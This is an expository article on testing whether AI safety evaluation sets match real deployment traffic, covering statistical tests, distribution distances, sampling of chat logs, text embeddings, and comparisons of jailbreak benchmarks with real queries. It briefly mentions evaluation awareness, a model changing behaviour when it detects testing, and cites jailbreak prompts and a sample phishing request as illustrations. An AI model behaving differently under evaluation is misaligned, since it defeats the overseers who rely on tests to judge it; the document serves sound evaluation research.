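# Testing whether safety evaluation sets match real deployment traffic

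## What it means to call an evaluation set representative

Before AI companies release a new language model, they test its safety by sending it a fixed collection of inputs (questions, requests, whole conversations), called the evaluation set, and counting the replies that break their safety rules. After release, the model receives different inputs from real users and from software that runs on top of it. These inputs are its deployment traffic. Developers use the counts for several purposes, such as comparing one model with the last, but a release decision also tends to rest on the prediction that a model that gave few harmful replies on the evaluation set will give few in use.

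The prediction depends on how the evaluation inputs relate to the real ones. A developer could compare a sample of each with a two-sample test, a standard statistical tool for checking whether two samples could plausibly have come from the same source.

Some practitioners doubt the link between test inputs and real ones. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which are standardised evaluation sets with a scoring method. The interviewees in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations, relying instead on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Uncertainty about whether benchmark results carry over to real conditions was one of the two main problems that Li and colleagues drew from the interviews, though five people are a very small sample.

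### From a test result to a forecast

Let x be an input, meaning everything the model receives before it replies. Evaluation inputs come from the probability distribution Q, and deployment inputs come from the probability distribution P. Let h(x) be the probability that the model behaves harmfully on input x.

We treat harm as a probability, h(x), rather than a yes or no because language models choose their words partly at random, so one input x can lead to different replies. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) describes an experiment with 401 benchmark prompts, each run three times through ChatGPT's chat interface and three times through OpenAI's programming interface, with web search on and off. Repeated runs of the same prompt gave inconsistent responses for up to 21% of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call h(x)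 the "elicitation probability" of a query. They found that a model that refuses a request nearly every time can still give usable instructions if the request is repeated enough. The value of h also depends on the judge. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge that flags borderline replies raises the harm rate without any change to the model.

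An evaluation estimates the harm rate E_Q[h], the average of h over the evaluation distribution. Users will encounter the harm rate E_P[h], the average of h over deployment. Estimating E_P[h] from test scores takes two steps.

The first step is to generalize from the prompts in the set to Q, the wider population they stand for. *New Report*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the score on a fixed list of questions, from "generalized accuracy", the score across the larger universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Ordinary statistics handles this step well. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful reply on 520 independent prompts, then E_Q[h], the expected rate of harmful replies across Q, is below 0.57% with 95% confidence.

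The second step is to infer harm under P from harm under Q, and the same 520 clean replies guarantee nothing about P. Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts in Portuguese, the evaluation set contains almost none, and the company launches the product in Brazil. Then E_Q[h] is close to zero, but E_P[h] can be close to one. Kaur makes the general point that if h is concentrated on inputs that are very rare under Q and very common under P, a clean result on Q places no upper limit on harm under P. Limiting harm under P therefore requires something that links the two distributions.

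In the strict sense, an evaluation set is representative if P = Q, meaning that inputs occur with the same probabilities in evaluation as in deployment. In practice a developer would settle for P and Q being close, and would then need a way to measure closeness. Even if P and Q were equal, an evaluation could miss rare failures because it uses far fewer inputs than deployment. Jones and colleagues separate this problem of scale from any mismatch between the distributions. If one input in 100,000 produces a harmful reply, an evaluation of 1,000 representative inputs will contain no harmful replies 99% of the time, while a million deployment inputs will produce about ten.

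### Where evaluation sets come from

Few evaluation sets are designed to copy P. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) write in the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that evaluations across the industry mostly mix handwritten prompts, synthetic prompts and real prompts that developers selected because they were difficult, severe or adversarial.

Handwritten prompts reflect the harms that their writers already had in mind. Synthetic prompts come from another language model, often under human direction. For the multi-turn tests of Claude Fable 5.1, released in 2026, Anthropic had policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model then wrote that user's messages. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) also had a model simulate the environment, including the results returned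 when the tested model called a software tool. They distinguish the realism of the task from the realism of the environment. An evaluation can use the same tasks that real programmers give a coding agent and still differ from real use because the simulated files and error messages look wrong.

Adversarial sets consist of attacks. The static jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use prompts that attacker models wrote to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores on these prompts do not represent their performance on real traffic.

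Sets drawn from past traffic are often unrepresentative, even though they contain real conversations. The same system card includes "Production Benchmarks", built from real conversations around cases that existing models were handling poorly. OpenAI describes the conversations as "representative of challenging examples from production data" and adds that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". Both statements can be true because the first is about challenging examples and the second is about average traffic. A claim that a set is representative can't be checked unless it names the population. How the conversations were selected matters more than where they came from. A set of last month's worst conversations does not approximate last month's P, as a uniform random sample of that month's conversations would.

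### What a two-sample test decides

Suppose a developer wants to know whether programming is equally common in evaluation prompts and real prompts. It samples 1,000 of each and finds 300 programming prompts in the evaluation sample and 340 in the real one. The gap of four percentage points may reflect a real difference between Q and P, or it may be chance, since two samples from the same source rarely match exactly.

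A two-sample test replaces that guess with a rule. The developer starts with the *null hypothesis*, the assumption that both samples came from the same distribution, so that P = Q. The developer then computes a number from the data that tends to grow as the samples diverge, here the gap between the two shares. The *p-value* is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if the null hypothesis were true, and for 300 against 340 it is about 0.055. The developer rejects the null hypothesis only if the p-value is no higher than a *significance level* chosen before looking at the data, conventionally 0.05, so the test does not reject it here.

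The rule can make two kinds of error. It can reject when P and Q are the same, which is a false alarm, or type I error. The significance level limits how often this happens when P and Q are the same, to at most one time in twenty at a level of 0.05. The rule can also fail to reject when P and Q differ, which is a miss, or type II error. The significance level does not limit how often misses happen. That depends on the test's *power*, the probability that it rejects when a difference of a stated kind and size is present.

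In the programming example, if the true shares were 30% and 34%, a test with 1,000 prompts on each side would have only about a 48% chance of detecting the difference (its power). With 5,000 on each side, the power would be about 99%. The developer who found p = 0.055 with the smaller samples has learned little, because the test would miss a real four-point gap about as often as it caught one. That p-value means that if the distributions were equal, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur about 5.5% of the time, not that there is a 5.5% chance the distributions are equal.

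### Measuring the size of a difference

A p-value depends on both how far apart the distributions are and how much data the developer collected, so with enough prompts, even a trivial difference gives a tiny p-value. The developer therefore needs a separate measure of the size of the difference. The simplest to interpret is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

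Take an invented service whose inputs fall into three categories.

| Category of prompt | Share under P | Share under Q | P minus Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| Personal advice | 0.38 | 0.30 | +0.08 |
| Dangerous substances | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.38 |

The event "the prompt concerns dangerous substances" has probability 0.02 in deployment and 0.40 in the evaluation set, a gap of 0.38. No other event does better. Programming alone gives 0.30, and programming and advice together give 0.38 again, being the complement of the third category. The total variation distance is therefore 0.38. The general formula for categories adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum:

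TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)| = ½ (0.30 + 0.08 + 0.38) = 0.38

The halving is there because every excess in one category is a shortfall in another, and the plain sum counts it twice.

### Different inputs and different behaviour

Suppose the model's rate of harmful replies is fixed within each category, at zero for programming prompts, 1 in 1,000 for advice prompts, and 1 in 20 for dangerous-substances prompts. It then produces about 203 harmful replies per 10,000 prompts on the evaluation set and about 14 in deployment. The model and h are the same in both places, and only the mix of inputs differs. A difference of this kind is called *covariate shift*.

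The harm rate can also change when the requests stay the same. Anthropic ran one set of clearly harmful single-turn requests on the model behind Claude Fable 5.1, with and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). Without one, 94.67% of responses were harmless. With a near-final version of the system prompt for the claude.ai website, 99.53% were harmless, so the failure rate fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about eleven.

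Whether this is a change in h or in x depends on what counts as input. If x is only the user's message, a two-sample test on the messages would find a perfect match between two settings with very different harm rates. If x includes the system prompt, the inputs differ and a test has some chance of detecting it. The wider definition is safer, and it should also include search results and tool outputs, because turning on web search in the ChatGPT experiment described above lowered benchmark accuracy by up to eight percentage points with the prompts unchanged.

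However x is defined, some changes fall outside it. A company may retrain the model between the evaluation and the launch, or place a filter between the model and the user. The standard of harm can also change. Li and colleagues distinguish a shift in the inputs from "concept shift", in which the meaning of a category such as hate speech changes over time, so that a reply that passed last year would fail today. All of these changes alter h. A test that compares inputs has no data on replies, so it can address only covariate shift. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, falls between covariate shift and a change in h, since a small cue in the input may produce a large change in behaviour.

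### The traffic that does not exist yet

For a release decision, an evaluation set should represent the traffic the new model will receive, but that traffic does not exist before release. A developer can compare the set only with traffic from an earlier model. Deployment simulation, in which the new model writes the next reply in real conversations from an older one, also depends on past inputs.

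Past traffic can differ from the traffic a new model will receive. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools, seasonal patterns and changes in privacy settings that affect which conversations a developer may use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that users may adapt to what a new model can do. For example, people who learn that a model can manage a whole software project will start giving it such projects. In a long conversation, the input at the fifth turn also contains four replies by the old model. The new model would have answered differently, and the user might then have asked something else.

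Call the earlier model's traffic P_old and the new model's P_new. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

TV(Q, P_new) ≤ TV(Q, P_old) + TV(P_old, P_new).

Before release, a developer can collect evidence about the first term on the right but has to assume the second, perhaps based on how much traffic shifted at previous launches. A beta test, which gives a limited group early access to the new model, offers some real data, but Jones and colleagues note that it does not address changes over time.

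### A case with one prompt in a thousand missing

Consider a developer in a favourable position. It has 5,000 evaluation prompts and 5,000 production prompts, both random samples, and traffic will not change at launch, so that P_old and P_new are the same. The two distributions agree in every respect except one: one production prompt in 1,000 is of a kind that the evaluation set lacks. In symbols,

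P = 0.999 Q + 0.001 R,

where R is the distribution of the missing kind, and Q gives that kind probability zero. The missing kind might be requests in a particular dialect, or conversations in which a user is in crisis, or a new style of attack.

The total variation distance between P and Q is 0.001, because the event "the prompt is of the missing kind" has probability 0.001 under one distribution and zero under the other, and no event has a larger difference in probability. The production sample will contain five such prompts on average, among 4,995 that look just like the evaluation set. The set-up does not determine h on those five, so the model may handle them perfectly or fail on every one. A service that receives ten million prompts a day will receive 10,000 of this kind.

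## Drawing the two samples

The developer in the last example had a random sample of all its production prompts, which real developers rarely have. Before computing any statistic, a developer must decide which traffic counts as deployment and what counts as one input. Both decisions limit what the test result applies to.

### Which traffic counts as deployment

The *sampling frame* is the set of inputs that the sample could have included. To define it, the developer has to name the product, the users, the languages and the weeks. The product has to be named because a developer may offer the same model through a chat app, a business version, an API and a coding agent, each with different users.

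In OpenAI's study of deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats (a mode that keeps no history), ChatGPT Enterprise, employees' conversations, and traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API (which other companies' software uses to call the model). They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software could not yet process. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and describe their estimates as most representative of "this filtered slice of production traffic".

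A two-sample test on that slice would cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations without files, but not a customer-service bot that runs on the API or a user who uploads a medical scan. The missing conversations may also be unusual in ways that matter for safety, since some people probably choose a temporary chat because of what they want to discuss.

The possible error has a simple limit. Let w be the share of all traffic that falls inside the frame, P_in the distribution of that traffic, and P_out the distribution of the rest. Then P = w P_in + (1 − w) P_out. If the evaluation set matches the slice perfectly, so that Q = P_in, its distance from the whole of deployment is

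TV(P, Q) = (1 − w) TV(P_in, P_out) ≤ 1 − w.

If the sampling frame leaves out 40% of traffic, an evaluation set could match the other 60% exactly and still be at a distance of 0.4 from deployment traffic as a whole.

The choice of weeks matters too. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations that users had with GPT-5.2 between 11 December and 31 January, a period that includes the Christmas holidays. They checked the forecasts against traffic from 12 to 26 March. A long window covers more kinds of use and evens out seasonal effects, but a short recent one is likely to look more like the traffic at launch. Their later analysis suggested that a short recent window might have been better than the long one they chose.

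### What counts as one input

The developer can sample prompts, turns, conversations or users, and each choice gives a different P. Suppose a service has 100 conversations, of which 90 contain one user message and 10 contain 30. The long conversations will make up about 10% of a random sample of conversations, but their messages will make up about 77% of a random sample of messages (300 of 390). Sampling users first, and then one message from each, gives someone who writes once a month the same weight as someone who writes all day.

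The right sampling unit depends on the forecast. Sampling turns suits a forecast of the harm rate per reply, while sampling users suits a forecast of the share of people who ever receive a harmful reply. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly from production and kept the conversation up to each sampled turn. When they repeated this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, they sampled conversations and regenerated the last reply in each. A two-sample test between those two collections could find a difference even if the users had behaved identically, because sampling by turn gives long conversations more weight.

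Confusion about units also affects the harm counts. Kaur describes a test in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. Anthropic reported that four prompts, or about 1.2%, had produced at least one response worse than a fixed refusal. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response because Anthropic did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than the refusal.

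### Repeated users and repeated templates

The standard formulas for a two-sample test assume that the inputs are independent. Prompts from one user break this assumption, because someone who asks about a Python error will probably ask about Python again a few minutes later. Prompts from one template, a fixed text with a few words swapped in each time, break it more severely. Evaluation sets have the same problem, since their writers often produce many variants of one idea.

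Suppose a sample has n prompts, with m from each user, and the developer wants to estimate the share that concern programming. Let σ² be the variance of a single prompt, scored 1 for programming and 0 otherwise. With independent prompts, the variance of the estimated share would be σ²/n. But each prompt has m − 1 companions from the same user, and each companion adds a covariance of ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between two prompts by one user. The variance becomes

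(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise estimate. For m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 5,000 prompts from 200 users give about the same precision as 1,470 independent ones. Collecting more prompts from the same users adds little. With 250 prompts from each user, the sample grows to 50,000, but the effective sample size rises only to about 1,930 and cannot exceed 200/ρ = 2,000 however many more are collected.

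A test that ignores clustering gives too many false alarms. With a design effect of 3.4 in both samples, a test that should reject 5% of the time when P = Q would reject about 29% of the time. Correcting for this design effect in the earlier comparison of 300 programming prompts with 340 would raise the p-value from 0.055 to about 0.30.

The formula above assumes clusters of equal size, which real traffic does not have. When sizes vary, m has to be the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen prompt belongs to. Suppose that 4,000 of 5,000 prompts come from 4,000 different people and the other 1,000 come from one automated script. Then m is about 201. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is about 21, and the 5,000 prompts give about as much information as 240 independent ones. Using the plain average cluster size, which is only 1.25, would wrongly suggest that clustering hardly matters.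 Kaur adds that the design effect corrects a variance, so putting the effective size into a formula for counts of rare events is only a rough approximation. A model that represents the correlation directly is better.

Clustering also changes how a developer should run a permutation test. The test pools the two samples, randomly reassigns the labels "evaluation" and "deployment" many times, and checks how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. If the developer shuffles single prompts, a script's 1,000 prompts will split almost evenly between the two sides, though in the real data they were all on one side. The shuffled gaps are therefore too small, and the real gap looks significant when it may only reflect one script. The developer has to reassign whole users or whole templates, so that the shuffled samples are as clustered as the real ones.

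To estimate deployment as it is, the developer should keep the repeats and treat prompts from the same script as one cluster. If one script sends 8% of a service's traffic, its prompts are 8% of the occasions on which the model could do harm. *Would this change your answer?*, a 2026 paper on whether models explain their own behaviour correctly, groups WildChat prompts that share their first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group. That is sensible for building a varied set of test prompts, but it changes P, as would deleting all the repeats.

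### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Researchers outside the companies usually have no access to production traffic, so they use public collections. The two best known are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

WildChat's creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, if they agreed to have their chats published. The original version contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) warns that WildChat does not represent ChatGPT's users as a whole, and cites research that found heavy users dominate it more than they dominate a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, list further gaps: the conversations are two to three years old, few involve tools or long tasks, and people who volunteer to share their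 chats may avoid sensitive subjects. In the subset they used, about 67% of conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, WildChat gives a rough guide to how often models misbehave in production.

A larger version, WildChat-4.8M, continues into the summer of 2025, but much of it consists of conversations that repeat the same templates. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) sampled 1,000 English conversations a month, about 27,000 in all. Of these, 4,335 used variants of one viral prompt for the image generator Midjourney, and 1,654 were near-identical transcripts that the paper labels "Blockman". Together they make up 22% of the sample. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) filtered out frequently repeated wording, which reduced the dataset's English part from 1,016,665 conversations to 247,830.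 The original million conversations have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one template in as many as 81,196 of them.

The standard release of WildChat-4.8M also leaves out 1.54 million conversations that its creators classed as toxic, about a third of the full collection. This omission may matter more for safety work, because a researcher who uses that release as P misses many of the inputs that a safety evaluation is about.

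WildChat also makes it hard to correct for repeated users. It identifies people only by a scrambled form of their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) counted 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses in the larger version after cleaning, or about 1.4 per address. One person can appear under many addresses, and people in an office can share one, so the number of conversations per person is unknown.

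*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from 210,479 IP addresses. They were collected between April and August 2023 from a free website where visitors could try 25 models, some of them side by side. Most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try out the latest models, and nearly half the conversations were with Vicuna-13B. Some topic clusters contained many prompts with the same template, which Zheng and colleagues suspect came from scripts.

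These visitors were largely testing models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) calls the conversations "evaluation sessions" and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early in them. This weakens the case for using LMSYS-Chat-1M to represent ordinary use, as Kaur does when comparing attack benchmarks with real queries. A small distance between an evaluation set and this collection might only mean that the set resembles other people's informal tests.

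Newer collections have their own selection effects. *ShareChat* (2025) gathers conversations that users published through shared links. This avoids the problem of users knowing that researchers will collect their chats, but people tend to share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. ChatGPT accounts for over 70% of the collection and Claude for less than 1%.

### How much prompts vary within one service

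WildChat records when and roughly where each prompt was sent, so researchers can use it to measure how much one sample of real traffic differs from another. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) did this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework they call LENS. They took the first prompt of each English conversation, removed exact duplicates, and built 192 pairs of datasets that differed in time, user group or place. They grouped users by how early they joined and how much they wrote. For each pair, they compared 1,000 prompts from one dataset with 1,000 from the other.

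Their main measure was MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human text. It works in four steps:

1. A language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings into groups, so that each sample becomes a set of shares, p and q, across the same groups.
3. For each λ between 0 and 1, one forms the mixture r = λp + (1 − λ)q and measures how far p and q are from it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖r) = Σ p log(p/r), which is zero when the two are equal.
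4. Each λ gives one point on a curve, with coordinates exp(−c·KL(q‖r)) and exp(−c·KL(p‖r)), where c is a fixed positive constant. MAUVE is the area under this curve.

Identical samples score 1, and samples with no groups in common score close to 0. Scores in between have no direct meaning, so a score of 0.54 does not mean that 54% of the prompts overlap. Seegmiller and Preum therefore scored 72 pairs of random samples from all the English prompts to see what scores chance alone would give.

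| What differed | Pairs | Average MAUVE | Comparisons lost to the matched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 72 | 0.96 | – |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% |
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% |

The gap over time is clearly larger than chance would produce, and it grew as the periods moved further apart. The figure for place is harder to interpret. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that dialect may explain part of it, but heavy users may too. Both of their example prompts from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story, one set in a television series and one in ancient Rome, and both from Pennsylvania ask for a script about American college sport. These look more like a few people's habits than differences between states. If a user's address stays in one region, splitting by place puts all of their prompts in one sample, while random sampling spreads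 them over both. The baseline of 0.96 therefore accounts for chance in which prompts are picked, but not for chance in which users live where.

The last column of the table comes from a separate performance experiment. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned two copies of three small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy on prompts from one side of each pair and the other on prompts that matched the test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which copy answered better. The mismatched copy lost 73% of these contests on average, which is not the same as a 73% fall in accuracy. Because the models were small and learned to follow instructions from a few thousand examples, the result is weak evidence about large commercial models with much broader training. The judge also scored helpfulness rather than safety. The loss rates do not follow MAUVE closely, since user groups differed less than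 time periods did but had twice the loss rate. This may be partly because both copies in the time experiment learned from overlapping stretches of the past.

### Comparing traffic with traffic

Real traffic keeps changing, so a large enough sample will show that this week's prompts differ from last week's. Rejecting P = Q for an evaluation set is therefore unsurprising. It is more useful to test whether the evaluation set differs more from deployment traffic than one week of that traffic differs from another.

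To judge how far an evaluation set is from real traffic, a developer can compute the same distance three times. The first comparison is between two random halves of one week's users, which shows how much distance sampling noise creates. The second is between two different weeks, which adds the ordinary drift of traffic. The third is between the evaluation set and one of those weeks. Suppose the total variation distances between topic shares are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.38. The distance between the evaluation set and a week of traffic is then more than seven times the distance between the two weeks.

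All three comparisons need the same unit, sample size and representation, because small samples differ somewhat even when they come from the same source. A regular user, such as a script that runs all month, will appear in both weeks and make them look more alike, without making the evaluation set look more like either week. Assigning each user or template at random to only one of the two weeks removes this bias.

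The comparison needs several pairs of weeks to give a range, because a holiday or a product launch can make any one week unusual, and misbehaviour rates also vary from week to week. The gap between the weeks in each pair should suit the purpose. For example, if a company builds its evaluation set six months before a launch, weeks six months apart show how much drift to expect by then.

A distance within the normal weekly range does not guarantee safety. Weekly drift may consist mostly of harmless changes, such as more homework questions in term time, while the evaluation set may lack the few inputs on which the model fails. Normal drift could easily hide a gap as small as the one missing prompt in 1,000 from the earlier example.

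## Turning prompts and transcripts into comparable data

Almost every prompt in a large sample is unique, so two samples share almost no exact texts, even when they are random halves of one week's traffic. A developer therefore converts each input x into features φ(x), such as word counts or the numbers in an embedding, and compares those. The choice of features determines which differences the test can find.

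### What features can hide

Write φ(P) for the distribution of φ(x) when x comes from P. A test that receives only features compares φ(P) with φ(Q), and these two are never further apart than P and Q. To see why, take any set B of feature values, and let A be the set of inputs that φ sends into B. Then

|φ(P)(B) − φ(Q)(B)| = |P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

This holds for every B, including the one with the largest gap, so TV(φ(P), φ(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q).

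This result is called the *data-processing inequality*. *On Distribution Testing in the Conditional Sampling Model* (2020) also states it for random functions, so it covers labels from a language model that might label the same prompt differently on a second run. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) connects the inequality with guessing. If an input is equally likely to come from P or Q, the best guess about its source is right with probability ½(1 + TV), which is 69% for the distance of 0.38 in the earlier three-category example. Processing the input first cannot raise this probability.

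The inequality guarantees that the inputs differ when the features do, but two samples with matching features may still differ in anything φ leaves out. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, acknowledge this limit in their own test, which checks whether a model's replies change when the prompt does. The test compares replies by the similarity of their embeddings, so failing to reject the null hypothesis means only that it detected no shift in those similarity scores.

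Kaur's comparison of attack benchmarks with real queries used a popular embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which by default ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces (words or fragments of words). In luciancap001's Hugging Face discussion, *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, Tom Aarsen replied for the Sentence Transformers project that the training texts were shorter than this limit and that longer inputs gave worse results.

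Suppose that every prompt begins with a pasted report of more than 256 word pieces, and that P and Q draw these reports from the same distribution. The user then writes "Summarise this in five points" under P, and "Write an email that imitates the author and asks the staff for their passwords" under Q. No prompt can occur under both, so TV(P, Q) = 1. But the embeddings have identical distributions, so TV(φ(P), φ(Q)) = 0, and no test on them can detect the difference, however large the samples. Prompts of this length are common. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports an average of 499 tokens for the 1,024 prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real chats.

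### Why testers discard information anyway

Although processing can only shrink the distance, the raw input is often a poor choice for testing when data is limited. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) showed this for images in *Failing Loudly*. They altered some handwritten digits and small photographs by adding noise, rotating them or removing part of a class, then counted how often different tests detected the change. With 500 images from the altered data, a test on the raw pixels detected 47% of the shifts, while a test on the outputs of a classifier trained to name the object detected 65%. With 10,000 images, the figures were 72% and 79%.

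Part of the reason is that the test examined each feature separately and divided the significance level by the number of features, a safeguard against false alarms known as the Bonferroni correction. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a single pixel had to reach a p-value of about 0.00006, while each of the classifier's ten outputs needed only 0.005. The classifier had also learned to ignore much of the variation that makes pixels noisy.

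Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that it is easy to construct a shift that leaves the features unchanged, but speculated that such shifts are very unlikely unless someone is trying to hide one. That is less reassuring for safety evaluations, because some users do try to disguise their requests, and shifts like the pasted reports above can occur without an attacker.

### Word counts and sentence embeddings

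The simplest representation of text is a list of word counts. The usual version, TF-IDF, multiplies the count of each word in a prompt by a weight that is larger for words found in few prompts. A developer can use it to detect changes in vocabulary and see which words differ. However, it treats two requests for the same thing as unrelated if they use different words, and it ignores word order. "How can I protect my server from this attack?" and "How can I protect my attack from this server?" have identical word counts. Counting pairs of neighbouring words, as Kaur did, captures some of the order.

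Sentence embeddings handle paraphrase better, but they still depend heavily on shared wording. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grant funding had a similarity of 0.96 to a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", and 0.98 to a negated version. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embeddings fail a similar test, in which a paraphrase should score well above a negation.

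Embeddings register a reversal of meaning, but often as a small change. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) traces much of this effect to word overlap, since reversing a sentence usually changes only a word or two, while a faithful rewrite changes nearly all of them. In all 180 ordinary comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding less than the rewrite did. When the experiment matched the two for word overlap, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. A test with enough data could detect a reversal, but no amount of data would let it detect a change in text beyond the cut-off.

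### Two attack benchmarks and 9,089 real queries

Kaur used both representations to compare two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Similarity within the benchmarks was 0.18 with TF-IDF and 0.19 with embeddings. Similarity between benchmark prompts and real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 with TF-IDF and 0.055 with embeddings.

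Kaur gives no p-value or confidence interval for these figures. A threefold gap in samples of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, although repeated templates in the benchmarks make the effective samples smaller. A bigger problem is that Kaur does not report how similar the real queries are to one another. If that figure is also about 0.055, a real query resembles a benchmark prompt as much as it resembles another real query, and the gap mainly shows that the benchmarks are narrow. A narrow set of real queries, such as 500 cooking questions, would produce the same pattern.

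Kaur also measured distances between whole samples, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD, a distance built from average pairwise similarities) and a second method. AdvBench and HarmBench were 0.014 to 0.022 from each other and 0.014 to 0.020 from the real queries. The two benchmarks differ from each other about as much as they differ from ordinary queries, so treating either as a sample of attacks in general would be risky.

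The distance between attack benchmarks and real attacks remains unmeasured. Deployment traffic mixes ordinary requests with some deliberate misuse, and Kaur treats LMSYS-Chat-1M as a sample of the ordinary requests. An attack benchmark could differ greatly from these requests but closely resemble the attacks a service receives, as its designers intend. Checking this would take a large sample of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

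Public chat logs contain some attacks. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) inspected the 200 longest prompts in WildChat and found that most were jailbreak attempts, coding requests or writing tasks with large blocks of pasted text. But a researcher who collects attacks by looking for long prompts or familiar opening phrases will find the conspicuous ones. A benchmark's distance from these attacks is weak evidence of its distance from attacks that look like ordinary requests. A company that relies on its own filters to find attacks has the same problem.

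### Labels and descriptions

A developer can also have people or a language model sort the prompts by topic or type of harm, then compare each category's share of the two samples. The result is easy to read, and using few categories helps when data is limited, but the comparison misses any differences within a category. If 2% of both samples carry the label "dangerous substances", the shares match even if the evaluation prompts are blunt requests and real users hide the request inside a chemistry assignment.

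Labelling errors usually shrink the measured distance as well. Suppose a labelling model correctly labels 80% of dangerous-substances prompts and wrongly applies the label to 10% of the others. In the earlier example, the true shares were 2% in deployment and 40% in the evaluation set. The labelled shares would be 11.4% and 38%, so the gap would fall from 0.38 to about 0.27.

Longer descriptions can reveal differences that other features hide. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can imitate users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They gave 24 simulators the goals of real WildChat users, 5,000 for coding and 5,000 for writing, and compared the resulting conversations with the originals. Every simulator looked close to real users when they embedded the raw conversations or only the user's messages. The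 gap became large when they instead embedded a language model's descriptions of how each user behaved, such as how the user made requests and gave feedback.

The main measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. On coding, the best simulator scored 0.246, compared with 0.028 for a second group of real users with similar goals. On writing, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.466, compared with 0.020 for real users. For every simulator, a simple classifier could tell real from simulated users by their descriptions at least 90.9% of the time. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced too many greetings and thanks and too few terse messages.

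The larger gap is consistent with the data-processing inequality, even though the description comes from the conversation, because the comparison is between two processed versions of the conversation. Embedding and clustering the raw conversation kept mostly its subject matter, which the simulators had copied from the real users' goals. Describing the behaviour first preserved information that was lost when the raw conversation was embedded directly.

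Mehri and colleagues also repeated the analysis with three embedding models and found that the simulators kept nearly the same ranking, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 on their main measure. This agreement supports the ranking but not the specific distances. All three versions also started from the same kind of description.

### The tested model's own activations

As a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. The model computes its reply from them, so any difference between prompts that affects its behaviour must appear somewhere in its activations. Embeddings from a separate model may miss some of these differences.

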